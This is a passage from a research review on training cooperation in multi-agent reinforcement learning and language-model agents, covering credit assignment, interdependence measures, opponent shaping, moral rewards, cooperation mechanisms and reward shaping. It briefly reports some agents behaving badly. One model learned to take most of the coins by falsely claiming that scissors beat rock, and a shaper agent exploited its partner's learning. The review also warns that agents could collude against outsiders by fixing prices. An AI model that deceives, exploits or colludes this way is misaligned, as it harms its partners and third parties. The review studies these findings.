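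Claus and Boutilier also tested agents that could observe their partners' choices. These agents learned only slightly better, because they still chose the best response to the partner's past behaviour. In a related game with penalties, the agents reached the best result once Claus and Boutilier biased their exploration towards actions that would bring a high reward if the partner matched them, while still taking account of what the partner was likely to do.

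### The idle agent

A shared reward pays an agent for its partner's work as well as its own. Suppose the partner serves four soups in half of the episodes and six in the other half, whatever the agent does. The agent can either stand idle or add one soup of its own. Both receive the team's total:

| | Partner serves 4 | Partner serves 6 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent stands idle** | 4 | 6 |
| **Agent adds one soup** | 5 | 7 |

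If the agent idles half the time, the average total is 5.5. Many learning algorithms make an agent's actions more likely after an episode with an above-average return and less likely after other episodes. Such an algorithm will make idling more likely after a total of 6 and working less likely after a total of 5, because the partner had a good round in the first case and a bad round in the second.

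Over many episodes the errors cancel out, and the agent earns 6 on average from working and 5 from idling. The shared reward therefore favours work here, but the agent needs many episodes to learn this, and it needs more with more teammates. With nine partners who each vary as much as this one, the agent would need about nine times as many episodes to detect the same difference of one soup. Matignon and colleagues note that in fully cooperative games an agent's reward often depends only weakly on its own actions.

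More episodes will not help if the agent's early efforts do harm. For example, a clumsy beginner might add half a soup on average but block the way to the stove, so that its partner makes one fewer. The team then does better when the agent stands idle, so the reward correctly teaches it to do that. But an idle agent gets no practice, so it may never become good enough to help the team.

The problems with the idle agent and in the climbing game have the same cause. Fulda and Ventura explain that each agent receives a reward that depends on what everyone did but credits it only to its own action, so it can't tell a bad action from a good one that failed because of what the others did. They call the result "action shadowing" and trace it to the credit assignment problem.

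A trainer can reduce the problem without scoring individual steps, for example by estimating what the team would have scored if the agent had stood idle and rewarding the agent only for the difference. In the table, idling would then always earn 0 and working 1. The estimate requires a second run or a good model of the task. This reward also gives the solo cook full credit for every soup it makes alone, so it encourages contribution without favouring cooperation.

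### Different policies with the same return

Even with perfect exploration and perfect credit assignment, the reward would not distinguish between the two cooks whose teams score five points. Which policy the agent learns depends on other things, such as its initial weights, what it happened to try first, and which policy is easier to learn. Cooking alone is probably easier, because the agent has to learn the kitchen's layout but not its partner's habits.

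The simple matching game already has this property. One pair may settle on the first action and another pair on the second, and both earn 10 every round. If we then pair an agent from the first pair with one from the second, they will earn nothing until one of them changes its action. Both original pairs earned a perfect return, but that return didn't measure how well either agent would do with a new partner.

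Rewarding only the final result also cannot favour one motive over another. An agent that values cooperation for its own sake, one that cooperates as a means to another goal and one that acts from fixed habit all earn the same return if they take the same actions in training.

*Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which agents earned a perfect score without sharing an understanding of their own signals. In each round, a sender sees whether the state is red or green and sends a signal it has invented. The receiver sees only the signal and opens or closes a switch. Both earn 1 if the action suits the state and −1 if it doesn't. The sender never sees the action, and the receiver never sees the state. The agents take turns in the two roles and learn by keeping tallies of the rewards that followed each use of a signal.

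After 10,000 rounds, pairs of agents earned the full reward of 1.00. Kondylidis and colleagues also checked whether the sender would have done what the receiver did if it had received its own signal. On average, the sender would have done the same in only 49% of rounds. In about 40% of the 1,000 repetitions it would have done so nearly always, and in another 40% almost never.

A pair can succeed this way because it has two separate codes, one for each direction. The same signal might mean red when agent A sends it and green when agent B sends it, and each agent has learned to respond correctly to the other. Neither agent ever has to interpret its own signals, so nothing reveals the contradiction.

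The contradiction causes trouble when a third agent joins, because it hears the same signal from A when the state is red and from B when it is green, and no single response suits both. Even after another 10,000 rounds, the average reward across all repetitions was 0.80. Pairs that had a shared code recovered, while the others mostly did not. When three agents interacted freely from the start, they earned 0.99, and the sender's intended action matched the receiver's in 98% of rounds.

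These agents were very simple, and Kondylidis and colleagues deliberately gave them almost no shared observations. Agents that can watch each other act would have more chances to notice a mismatch. But the experiment shows that an agent can score perfectly with one partner while completely misunderstanding that partner. Adding a partner to the early training was enough to fix this, without a new kind of reward.

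### Measuring who depends on whom

If two ways of working earn the same score, a trainer needs another way to measure the difference. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a measure for Overcooked, a cooking game much like the kitchen in this report, and uses it to examine agents that had learned mainly from a shared task reward.

Their measure uses a notation from automated planning called STRIPS, which describes each action by the facts that must hold before it and the facts that it changes. Two actions by different agents are interdependent when the first creates a condition that the second requires:

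add(giver's action at time t) ⊆ pre(receiver's action at time t + k)

Here "add" stands for the facts that an action makes true and "pre" for the facts that it needs. The interdependence is constructive if it also meets two conditions:

- *It reaches the goal.* The object that passes between the agents ends up as part of the finished task.
- *It does not loop.* The giver never gets the object back in the same state, and the receiver had not already held it in that state.

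For example, one cook puts an onion on the counter, and the other can pick it up only because it is there. These two actions count as one constructive interdependence as long as the onion ends up in a soup and the cooks haven't passed it back and forth.

The measure doesn't account for intention. If the solitary cook drops a spare onion and its partner uses it, the exchange counts. The measure also misses help that involves no such dependence. An agent that steps out of a doorway, or takes over the serving because its partner is busy with onions, may be adjusting well and still receive no credit. A low count therefore shows the agents rarely built on each other's actions, but it doesn't prove they ignored each other.

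Biswas and colleagues tested agents trained with four methods: FCP, MEP, HSP and COLE. Each method creates a varied population of partners through self-play, then trains an agent with partners drawn from it. The methods differ mainly in how they make the partners diverse. The agents played in two kitchens. In one, neither player could reach everything, so they had to cooperate. The other was a ring around a central counter, where each player could make soup alone, so cooperation was optional. Passing onions across the counter was more efficient than carrying them around it, but only if the partner took part.

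COLE and HSP both scored 120 in self-play in the optional kitchen, but COLE's games averaged 10.23 constructive interdependencies, compared with 1.82 in HSP's. The two would look like equally good partners if judged by score alone.

Biswas and colleagues then paired each agent with a scripted partner that kept placing onions on the central counter. The agent's best course was to pick them up, cook them and serve the soup. COLE had 0.60 constructive interdependencies, compared with 4.43 for two players who both followed the plan. MEP could have reached 6.59, but its result was 0.83 according to the paper's table and 1.83 according to the text, both low. HSP and FCP used none of the onions they were offered and served no soup.

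The human study gave the following results, averaged over all games:

| Agent | Score, optional | Score, required | Constructive interdependencies, optional | Constructive interdependencies, required | Human offers ignored, optional | Human offers ignored, required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 56.9 | 1.89 | 11.37 | 70% | 38% |
| MEP | 50.0 | 44.1 | 0.92 | 8.69 | 82% | 40% |
| HSP | 41.1 | 60.6 | 1.38 | 12.05 | 81% | 41% |
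| FCP | 22.6 | 35.3 | 0.97 | 7.06 | 98% | 37% |

Biswas and colleagues recruited 36 students, of whom 5 took part in a pilot and 31 in the final study. Their paper gives both 36 and 31 as the number of participants.

The correlation between score and constructive interdependence was 0.81 where cooperation was required, but only 0.19 where it was optional. In the required kitchen, players cannot make soup without passing things to each other, so more soups almost automatically mean more interdependencies. In the optional kitchen, there were so few interdependencies that the measure hardly varied, which by itself tends to weaken a correlation. The low correlation shows that teams could score well with little exchange, but we can't tell from it whether more exchange would have raised their scores.

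The ignored offers are more direct evidence that the agents failed to respond. In the optional kitchen, the agents left between 70% and 98% of offers unused. Some of these may not have been offers, because the measure counts any action that could enable the partner's next one, and people also put things down to free their hands. This seems unlikely to explain most of the gap between the two kitchens, though people had more freedom in the optional one to put things down for reasons of their own.

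In the extended version of the paper, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) report that people in the optional kitchen gave an average rating of 3.33 out of 5, slightly but significantly above neutral, to the statement that their partner responded to their attempts to work together. Biswas and colleagues take this as a warning against relying on people's impressions. Alternatively, the agents may have adjusted in ways that people noticed but the measure didn't capture, such as by keeping out of the way.

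Human partners can also hide an agent's weakness. Biswas and colleagues point out that a person may make up for an idle or unresponsive agent, so the team still scores well. The idle-agent problem therefore affects evaluation as well as training. A skilled and patient human partner may be the least suitable for revealing what an agent cannot do.

### Adding interdependence to the reward

Biswas and colleagues also tried using their measure for training. They added it to the task reward with a weight of 0.3:

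r = r(task) + 0.3 × r(teaming)

This reward adds a term, r(teaming), based on constructive interdependencies, to the task reward. Interdependence rose steadily over 5 million training steps in FCP, MEP and HSP agents trained with the added term, but hardly changed in agents trained with the task reward alone. Task scores were about the same in both cases.

These equal scores support the argument about underdetermination, because agents could cooperate more or less closely and still serve about as many soups. Adding a modest extra term determined how closely they worked together, which the task reward alone had left open.

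The equal scores are also a little puzzling. If passing onions over the counter is more efficient, agents that learned to do it should have served more soup. Perhaps they sometimes passed onions when it didn't save time, which the measure still counts as long as the onion ends up in a soup. Or perhaps they needed longer to become good at it.

Biswas and colleagues call these experiments preliminary. They report training curves for the quantity they rewarded, but no games between the retrained agents and people. So the agents learned to produce more constructive interdependencies in training, but we don't know whether they would accept an onion from a partner they hadn't trained with.

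### Making the result more informative

A defender of outcome reward can reply that many of these failures come from poorly chosen tasks and partners. If the result looks the same whether or not the agent cooperates, the trainer should change the situation so that the results look different.

The simplest change is to require cooperation. In a kitchen where neither player can finish alone, an agent that never hands anything over gets no reward, so the reward strongly favours handovers. With human partners, agents in this kitchen ignored about 40% of offers, roughly half the rate in the kitchen where cooperation was optional. But an agent can complete such a task with a rigid routine, and because handovers are always required, it gets no practice in deciding when one is worthwhile.

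Varied partners help the reward distinguish cooperating from working alone. Suppose the agent sometimes meets a partner who cooks well but never leaves the stove. The solo cook may then serve three soups while its partner waits, whereas the supplying cook and this partner still serve five. The reward can now select between the two policies because their returns differ. The scripted partner in the Overcooked study had this effect. HSP and FCP scored zero with it, so their failure to cooperate was plain from the score alone.

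There is some evidence that this also holds for language models. *Large Language Models over Networks* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work in which a model trained with a fixed partner learned to act independently, while models trained together under a shared task reward learned to cooperate. The paper adds that this assumes a fixed team, and that cooperation with partners an agent never trained with remains an open problem.

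Training with diverse partners does not guarantee cooperation, however. FCP, MEP, HSP and COLE all use diverse partners, and their agents still ignored most offers in the optional kitchen. This is probably because few of the training partners depended on handovers, since they came from self-play, where handovers rarely develop. Partners who all cook alone, even in different ways, give an agent little reason to learn to share. The trainer may have to add partners who need help, or who stop working when their offers go unanswered.

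Better exploration can then help the agent discover that responding to such partners pays, as it helped Claus and Boutilier's agents in the game with penalties. A different way of learning from failed attempts can help too. In the climbing game, agents that ignored penalties found the best result far more often than ordinary learners did, under the same reward. Fulda and Ventura also prove that a team of Q-learners will reach the best joint result under three conditions:

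- each agent learns the best response to the others;
- no agent's preferred action rules out the joint action that would pay it most;
- there is only one best joint action, so the agents can't split between two.

One way to meet the second condition is to design a task in which each agent has an action that is best whatever its partners do. This makes outcome reward reliable but removes any reason to pay attention to partners. An agent trained only on such tasks could earn the highest possible score without ever learning to adjust to them. A task can teach responsiveness only if the best action depends on what partners are doing, and those are also the tasks in which exploration is difficult.

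With suitable tasks and partners, a shared outcome reward can teach an agent to hand things over, accept offers and adapt to different people. But it cannot distinguish terminal from instrumental cooperation, because the agent and its partner receive the same score in every episode. An agent that cares about its partner therefore has no reason to act differently from one that cares only about its own score, however many partners they meet, unless the agent's interests conflict with its partner's.

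## Outcome reward when interests partly conflict

Suppose the kitchen now pays each cook separately, for the soups it serves itself. Bringing onions to the other cook still helps that cook, but takes time from one's own soups. This is a mixed-motive task, in which the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The prisoner's dilemma reduces such a task to one choice each. Both agents decide at the same time whether to cooperate (bring the other onions) or defect (keep them), and each cell gives the agent's payoff first:

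| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the partner cooperates with probability p, whatever the agent does. Cooperating earns 3p on average, and defecting earns 5p + (1 − p) = 4p + 1. Defecting is better by p + 1, which is always positive. A learning algorithm that treats the partner as a fixed part of the environment will therefore keep making defection more likely. If the partner learns in the same way, each ends up earning 1, when both could have earned 3 by cooperating.

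Repetition changes the sum if the partner responds to what the agent did. Tit-for-tat is a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Against it, three simple policies earn the following average totals:

| Chance of another round | Average number of rounds | Always cooperate | Always defect | Alternate, defecting first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
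| 0.5 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6.7 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 15 | 9 | 13.9 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 | 14 | 26.3 |

Cooperating throughout is the best of the three when the chance of another round exceeds two thirds. But at the start of training, an agent's partner doesn't yet reciprocate, so defecting doesn't reduce the agent's later reward. Each agent has a reason to cooperate only if the other already reciprocates, and as in the climbing game, neither gains by cooperating first.

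### What ordinary training did to language models

Language models might escape this trap, since they begin training with habits of fairness learned from human text. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested this by training models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in self-play, with each copy rewarded for its own payoff. The models played ten rounds of three games:

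- *The prisoner's dilemma*, with the actions renamed A and B so that the models could not simply recall the famous game.
- *Split No-Comm*, in which two agents divide hats, books and balls. Both know what each item is worth to each of them, and each asks for a quantity without discussion.
- *Trust-and-Split*, in which two agents divide ten coins. Each privately holds rock, paper or scissors, and a coin is worth 10 to the agent with the winning hand and 1 to the other. They exchange one message each and then ask for a number of coins.

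If the agents ask for more than is available, they receive shares in proportion to their requests. In Trust-and-Split, two agents that both ask for everything get five coins each, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5. If they instead give all the coins to the agent with the winning hand, the average is 50, and both benefit equally over many rounds.

Training made every model family greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models' average rewards began above the greedy level and gradually fell to it. In Trust-and-Split, the agents' messages looked cooperative because they told each other their hands honestly, but they then asked for all the coins.

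### Advantage Alignment

As a remedy, Piche and colleagues tried Advantage Alignment, an algorithm that three of them had helped develop for small networks. It is a form of opponent shaping, in which an agent's training takes account of the agent's effect on what its partner learns. LOLA, an early opponent-shaping method, did this by modelling the partner's next update, but the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of weights, which makes it impractical for language models.

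Advantage Alignment changes only the number that tells the algorithm how strongly to reinforce an action. Ordinary training uses the advantage, which is the return that followed the action minus the average return in comparable games. Advantage Alignment adds a second term:

Cₜ = Aₜ + β · γ · Bₜ · Sₜ

Sₜ = γAₜ₋₁ + γ²Aₜ₋₂ + γ³Aₜ₋₃ + …

- Cₜ is the credit for the agent's action in round t. A positive value makes the action more likely and a negative value makes it less likely.
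- Aₜ is the agent's own advantage. Used alone, it gives ordinary training.
- Bₜ is the partner's advantage in the same round, so it is positive when the round went better than usual for the partner.
- Sₜ adds up the agent's own advantages in earlier rounds, with recent rounds counting most. It is positive if the agent has been doing well.
- β sets the strength of the added term, and γ is the discount.

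Piche and colleagues used β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9 for the prisoner's dilemma. With these values, if cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +4 for its partner, the added term is 0.5 × 0.9 × 4 × S, or 1.8S. If the agent has been doing well and S is 2, the credit for cooperating is −1 + 3.6 = 2.6, so training reinforces it. If the agent has been doing badly and S is −2, the credit is −1 − 3.6 = −4.6, so training discourages it. Training does the opposite with actions that hurt the partner, reinforcing them after bad rounds and discouraging them after good ones.

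The formula rests on the assumption that the partner chooses an action more often when it expects a higher return from that action. An agent that helps after good treatment and retaliates after bad treatment raises the return from treating it well, so a partner that learns from its returns should learn to cooperate.

The update uses the partner's advantage only after multiplying it by the agent's own record, S. In the first round there is no record, so S is zero and the partner's result has no weight. The partner's success has no value of its own in the update, so the formula is designed to teach reciprocity.

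### How well it resisted exploitation

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a small 2024 model, with this update in eight separate runs. For comparison they trained greedy agents on their own payoffs and cooperative agents on the sum of both players' payoffs. The average rewards per round in Trust-and-Split were:

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
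| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative | Cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperative | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The cooperative agents did best among themselves and worst against a greedy partner. The Advantage Alignment agents gave up some of the joint gain but lost little to greedy partners. A greedy agent also earned less with them than a cooperative one did, 30.0 compared with 37.1. In the prisoner's dilemma, the Advantage Alignment agents averaged 2.96 with each other in a smaller set of runs, and 1.0 when β was zero.

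Piche and colleagues also trained new agents against fixed partners. One trained against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort, learned to take most of the coins, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock. Another, trained against an Advantage Alignment agent, learned to cooperate.

In the last row of the table, the agents took more than an equal share from a partner that never retaliated, which seems to show what motivates them. Piche and colleagues call them partly exploitative, but two of the eight runs failed and produced greedy agents, which distorts the averages. If those two treated the cooperative partner as ordinary greedy agents did, the other six earned about 43 and their partner about 44. The same calculation for Split No-Comm gives about 131 and 114, so the successful agents did take some advantage of their partner in that game.

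Even an equal split would not show that an agent is committed to its partner. These agents trained with current and earlier copies of themselves, so they may split equally out of a habit learned in games where partners retaliated against greed. One could test this by continuing the training with a partner that always cooperates and seeing whether the agents still split equally.

The method is also fragile. All three runs with a different model, Olmo3 7B, broke down and produced malformed text. Training requires the partner's advantages, which a developer will rarely have when the partner is another company's agent. The finished agent doesn't need them. If β is too large, agents can raise the added term by doing badly themselves, because a negative record multiplied by a bad result for the partner is positive.

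### Shaping a partner for good or ill

An agent can influence how its partner learns without benefiting the partner. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained one copy of Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, to shape another copy's learning. The partner updated its weights after every 20-round episode. The shaper updated only after five episodes and was given a running count of past outcomes, so its training favoured play that increased its reward over several of the partner's updates.

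In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners ended in mutual defection and earned 1.00 each. When one player was a shaper, it earned 3.96 and its partner earned 0.10, less than the partner would have earned from mutual defection. The shaper cooperated often at first and then less and less, while its partner kept cooperating.

Garcia Segura and colleagues then changed the shaper's payoffs, but not the partner's, so that mutual cooperation gave the shaper its highest reward. The same method then produced cooperation in every run, with rewards of 5.88 for the shaper on its new scale and 2.86 for the partner. In the stag hunt, where two hunters do best by hunting a stag together but can each catch a hare alone, a shaper raised both players' rewards from 1.30 to 3.96 with the payoffs unchanged.

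The shaper therefore learned a skill it could use for whatever its reward favoured. Advantage Alignment is more constrained, because its update links helping the partner to the agent's own good results. But neither method gives the agent a reason to forgo a gain that the partner cannot punish.

### Rewards for keeping a norm or raising joint welfare

A trainer who wants the partner to count can put it into the reward. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, did this with another copy of the same Gemma model. Their prisoner's dilemma pays 4 for defecting against a cooperator, where the table above has 5, and is otherwise identical. They compared four rewards, all with a penalty of 6 for an answer that was not a legal move:

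| Name | Reward for each move |
|---|---|
| Game | Own payoff |
| Deontological | −3 for defecting if the partner cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 |
| Utilitarian | Own payoff + partner's payoff |
| Game + deontological | Own payoff, minus 3 for breaking the norm |

In a single round of this game, defecting gains the agent one point whatever the partner does. The norm penalty of 3 for defecting applies only if the partner cooperated in the previous round, where it outweighs that gain, so the combined reward favours copying the partner's last move. Under the utilitarian reward, cooperating earns 6 and defecting 4 if the partner cooperates, or 4 and 2 if the partner defects, so cooperating is always better by two points.

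With the game reward alone, the agent learned to defect even against a tit-for-tat partner, even though five rounds of mutual cooperation earn 15 and constant defection earns at most 8. The likely reason is that training credited each move only with its immediate reward, so the agent could not learn from its partner's reciprocity that defecting now would reduce its later rewards. Tennant and colleagues used a software library whose standard version, as Garcia Segura and colleagues note, cannot handle rewards spread over several moves.

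Agents trained on the deontological reward almost never defected against a cooperator. Those trained on the utilitarian reward learned mutual cooperation with a tit-for-tat opponent. When Tennant and colleagues trained agents on the game reward first and then switched to either of these rewards, the agents partly unlearned their selfish strategy.

Tennant and colleagues next tested the agents on four other games, with new names for the actions and a partner that moved at random. The deontological agents still cooperated with partners that had just cooperated, and mostly defected against those that had just defected. The utilitarian agents cooperated almost all the time, because they had learned the action that raised joint welfare in training. They cooperated even in a game designed so that defecting gives the higher joint payoff.

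In training, cooperation was the best action whatever the partner did, so an agent could earn the full reward without reading the payoffs or the partner's last move. The agents' behaviour also changed when the researchers swapped the meanings of the two action names used in training, which suggests that what the agents had learned depended partly on the names themselves.

The utilitarian reward comes closest to valuing the partner's success for its own sake, but the agent trained on it did not adjust its behavior to what would help. The deontological agent responded to its partner, but its reward concerned only its own conduct and would have been the same if its cooperation had not helped the partner. Training on several games, including some where the joint good requires defection, would be a fairer test of whether a welfare reward can teach concern for the result.

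### Changing the incentives instead of the agent

A developer can train only its own agents. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde argues that we cannot assume every agent in an open market of agents from many companies has had moral training, or that such training will survive pressure to earn more. The alternative is to change the rules of the interaction so that selfish agents find it worthwhile to cooperate.

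Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared several ways of doing this. They used six language models from 2024 and 2025, counting one model with and without reasoning, and told each to maximise its own points. The games were the prisoner's dilemma and three other social dilemmas, with these additions:

- *Repetition.* The same players meet again with probability 0.8 and see the last three rounds.
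- *Reputation.* Players change partners each round and see the new partner's record. A fuller version adds the records of that partner's past partners.
- *Mediation.* Players may hand their decision to a mediator whose plan is public. For example, it could cooperate for both if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone.
- *Contracts.* Players agree on payments that depend on their actions. In the first table above, suppose that anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay the victim 3. Defecting then earns 2 instead of 5 and being exploited pays 3 instead of 0, so cooperation is the better choice either way.

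The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them. On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 the payoff when everyone cooperates, the averages were:

| Rules | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, own record | 0.321 | – |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.227 | – |
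| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earn more become more common. This selection brought cooperation close to the maximum when there was a mechanism, but reduced the already low cooperation when there was none.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be stable under each family of rules, provided the relationship is long enough in cases where cooperation depends on future rounds. But universal defection is also stable, so the agents still have to find the better outcome. Contracts seem to make this easier because they show the changed payoffs directly, whereas agents have to interpret a reputation record. In the reputation games, the models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. The ranking may depend on details such as the vote, since the study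 tried only one or two versions of each mechanism.

The models mostly explained their choices by their own payoff and by what rational players would do, as expected given their instructions. The same models scored 0.072 without a mechanism, so the contracts hadn't given them any commitment that carried over to games without a mechanism. This result doesn't help a developer whose agent will work where nobody enforces contracts. It may be enough for the operator of a marketplace, who would still have to check that the agents aren't cooperating at the expense of outsiders, for instance by fixing prices.

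### When reciprocity is enough

A developer may have good reason to want only dependable reciprocity. The cooperative agents in Trust-and-Split earned 17.5 while a greedy partner earned 50.6, and a user whose agent negotiates like that has good reason to complain. Such agents also harm third parties, since a greedy agent that meets enough of them has no reason to change. Tewolde and colleagues describe players who always cooperate as free riders of a second kind, because they leave others to take the losses that come with punishing defectors.

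Reciprocity is also compatible with commitment as Bratman describes it, since each partner's intention need last only as long as the other's.

Reciprocity is probably enough for two companies' agents that trade every day and can check what the other delivered. It gives less protection when the relationship is about to end. If both players know a round is the last, defecting against a cooperator yields 5 instead of 3, and the partner cannot retaliate. The partner also cannot retaliate if it cannot observe what the agent did or is too weak to respond. An agent that cooperates only to increase its own return has no reason to keep cooperating in any of these cases.

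Reciprocity can also punish a partner who was unable to cooperate. A cook who brings no onions may have kept them, or may be stuck behind a blocked path. A committed agent would clear the path for a stuck cook, but tit-for-tat would withhold onions in either case. Advantage Alignment has the same weakness, because the agent's past advantages fall by the same amount whether its partner was greedy or unlucky.

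## Rewarding steps of the joint work

With a process signal, a trainer can reward a good handover even in a round that goes badly, but the trainer then has to decide what makes a step good. Suppose again that an agent puts an onion on the counter at step 40, and that it also tells its partner that few onions are left. The trainer could score:

- *the step's effect on the team*, such as how many more soups the team serves because of the onion;
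- *a message's value to its hearers*, such as how much better the partner can plan once it knows that onions are short;
- *a judge's opinion*, such as the mark that a person or a language model gives the step after reading what happened.

### Measuring what a step changed

The difference reward is the team's result minus the result without the agent's action:

D = G(action) − G(default)

G is the number of soups the team serves, and the default is a fixed substitute for the action, such as keeping the onion. If the team serves five soups after the handover and would otherwise have served four, D is 1. If the partner already had plenty of onions, the team serves five either way and D is 0.

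The second term doesn't depend on the agent's action, so the action with the highest D also gives the team the best result. As with the idle agent, the subtraction removes much of the partner's luck, but here it applies to one step instead of a whole episode.

Since only one of the two runs takes place, developers usually train a second network, known as a critic, to predict how the other would have ended. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, point out that a team of language models can often replay the moment instead. If the agents read nothing except the written record of the run, a trainer can return to any point in that record, change one message, and let the team carry on. Their method, C3, does this in three steps:

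1. At a recorded message, ask the same agent for several alternative messages.
2. Insert each alternative and let the rest of the team finish the task, usually several times.
3. Credit each alternative with its average result minus the average result of the others.

Suppose one agent writes a plan and another solves the problem from it. If plan A leads to a correct answer in three of four continuations and plan B in one of four, A's credit is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 and B's is −0.5.

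To check these credits, Chen, Sun and colleagues ran 16 fresh continuations of each alternative as a reference. C3's ranking from four continuations had a correlation of 0.69 with this reference, while two such references had a correlation of 0.73 with each other. A critic trained on the same runs reached only 0.29. A pair of small Qwen models trained with C3 solved 82.8% of the problems in MATH500, a mathematics benchmark, compared with 74.5% for a pair whose training gave every message in a run the same score. That comparison limited each answer to 512 tokens (word fragments). With a limit of 2,048, C3 improved on the untrained pair by an average of only 2.3 points across four benchmarks, and training with a critic improved on it by 1.2.

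Replaying works only if the record includes everything that affects what happens next, such as search results and the contents of the agents' memories. It doesn't work with a human partner, whom a trainer cannot return to an earlier step. The method also becomes less informative in longer chains of agents. Chen, Sun and colleagues split the continuations into two halves and used each half to rank the first agent's messages. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.64 in a chain of two agents and 0.01 in a chain of ten. Random variation roughly doubled in the longer chain, but the correlation fell mainly because the first agent's choice of message hardly affected the final answer.

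Removing the agent altogether takes less computation. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes a method that credits an agent with the team's result minus the result the team gets without it, and reports gains that vary between models and datasets. Chen, Sun and colleagues object that an empty message puts the remaining agents in a situation they rarely meet in normal play, so the difference partly measures how badly they cope with it. This shifts the credit of all the alternatives at one point by the same amount, so the trainer can still rank them but can't fairly compare one agent's credit with another's.

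A difference reward depends on what the partner currently does, however the trainer calculates it. In the climbing game, an agent that tries action 1 while its partner plays action 2 gets −30 instead of 7, so its difference reward is −37. The difference reward gives the agent clearer information about its own action, but it can still discourage the first attempt at cooperation.

### Hints that leave the best policy unchanged

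A trainer can encourage first attempts by adding a bonus for progress, such as one point for each onion on the counter. But an agent can collect this bonus repeatedly by putting an onion down, picking it up and putting it down again. Potential-based shaping is a way to add bonuses that an agent cannot exploit like this. The trainer gives every state of the task a number Φ, its potential, and adds the following to the reward whenever the state changes from s to s′:

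F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

γ is the same discount that the learning algorithm uses. Let γ be 0.9, and let the potential be 0 while the agent holds the onion, 1 when the onion is on the counter, 2 when it is in the pot, and 0 once the episode is over. Putting the onion on the counter gives a reward of 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. Picking it up again gives 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1, which is discounted to −0.9 because it comes one step later, so the loop's total reward is zero.

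The same happens over a whole episode. If the partner moves the onion to the pot and the episode ends with the soup, the added rewards are 0.9, 0.8 and −2. After discounting they come to 0.9 + 0.72 − 1.62 = 0. In general, the intermediate potentials cancel, and over T steps the total is

γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

If the last state always has a potential of zero, shaping adds the same total to every policy's score from a given starting state, so the policy that was best before is still best. The agent benefits because it receives 0.9 as soon as the onion reaches the counter, instead of waiting for the final score.

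Ng and colleagues proved this for single agents in 1999. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) extends the proof to several players, each with its own potential. Rewards of this form leave the game's equilibria unchanged. For any other form, there is some game in which the equilibria may change. According to *ARMS* (2026), the equilibria in tasks without randomness also stay the same if, with the other agents' behaviour fixed, the new rewards rank all possible runs in the same order as the old ones.

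The guarantee covers which policies are best, but not how quickly an agent finds them. *SAT-MARL* (2020) notes that shaping can help or hurt performance, depending on the task and the potentials. It also broke the rule about γ by using 1 for the shaping and 0.95 for most of the learning, and found that this made little practical difference.

The guarantee is also a limitation for a trainer who wants cooperation. If the solo cook and the supplying cook both earn five points, they still tie after shaping. The agent may discover handovers first and keep making them, but the reward doesn't favour them. Shaping also preserves the poor equilibrium of 7 in the climbing game, as well as the better one of 11. To break a tie in favour of cooperation, the trainer has to change what counts as success, as the interdependence bonus did in Overcooked.

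### What a message is worth to its hearers

A single message seldom changes the team's result, and the team may succeed or fail for other reasons. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces CoSIR, a method that scores a message by how much it helps the agents that receive it identify the right answer.

The training task uses a table that rates four options on five attributes. Each rating is −1 (poor), 0 (average) or +1 (good), and the option with the highest total is correct. Two to four agents each see part of the table, then take turns speaking in ordinary language. In some versions, the ratings everyone can see favour a wrong option, and the team can find the right one only by combining what its members know privately. After the discussion, each agent privately chooses an option and gives a total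 for every option.

A program works out how likely each option is to be best, given what an agent has seen and heard. It considers every complete table that fits those ratings, leaves out tables with a tie for first place, and calculates the share in which each option wins. Suppose there are only two options, A and B, which are equal on every known rating and have one rating missing each. The two missing ratings can take nine combinations, of which three are ties. A wins in three of the other six, so its probability of being best is 1/2. If the agent hears that A's missing rating is +1, only two combinations remain, and A wins in both, so its probability rises to 1. If the agent hears that the rating is 0 instead, the probability stays at 1/2.

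The surprisal of the correct option y* is the negative logarithm of its probability. It is zero for an agent whose information makes the answer certain, and it increases by one bit each time the probability halves. Team surprisal adds this up over all the agents:

Φ = −[log₂ P₁(y*) + log₂ P₂(y*) + … + log₂ Pₙ(y*)]

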